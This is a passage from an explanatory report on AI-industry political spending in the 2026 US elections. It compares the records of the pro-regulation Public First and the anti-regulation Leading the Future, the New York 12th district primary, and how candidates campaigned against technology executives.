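Two networks funded by people in the AI industry fought over regulation. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates, supports stricter rules. It spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

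Leading the Future has the better record mostly because many of its candidates held safe seats. Most of those it backed in competitive races lost. Neither record is strong evidence of what voters thought of AI, because the networks largely stayed out of close contests in November. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

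The most visible exception was South Carolina, where two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million on the losing Republican senator, Darline Graham. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that several Republicans supported by Public First also lost. Being a Republican seems to have hurt candidates more in November than being backed by the AI industry.

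Primaries offer a fairer test because the candidates belong to the same party. The most expensive direct contest between the two networks was in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First, on the advocates' side, spent $15 million for him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher.

The victory may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that its president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a planned $25 million donation, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

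Advocates gained some influence in Congress when Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California, won House seats with Public First's help. They still may not be able to pass a federal law. A bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate and could face a veto, so Leading the Future can block one by keeping enough senators opposed.

### Whom the candidates attacked

Candidates blamed people more openly than poll questions invited voters to. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats campaigned against technology companies and their owners. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who became worried about extinction after reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book, blamed the industry and promised to protect Americans from "AI billionaires".

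The campaign was less encouraging for executives who issue warnings. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, complained that technology leaders had predicted mass job losses without explaining how AI would help ordinary people. Persily thought their public warnings had added to voters' anxiety. Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate in Georgia, used such warnings against the people who gave them, saying in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI risks human extinction. Voters could hold the same charge against Amodei, even though his money had helped to elect supporters of regulation.
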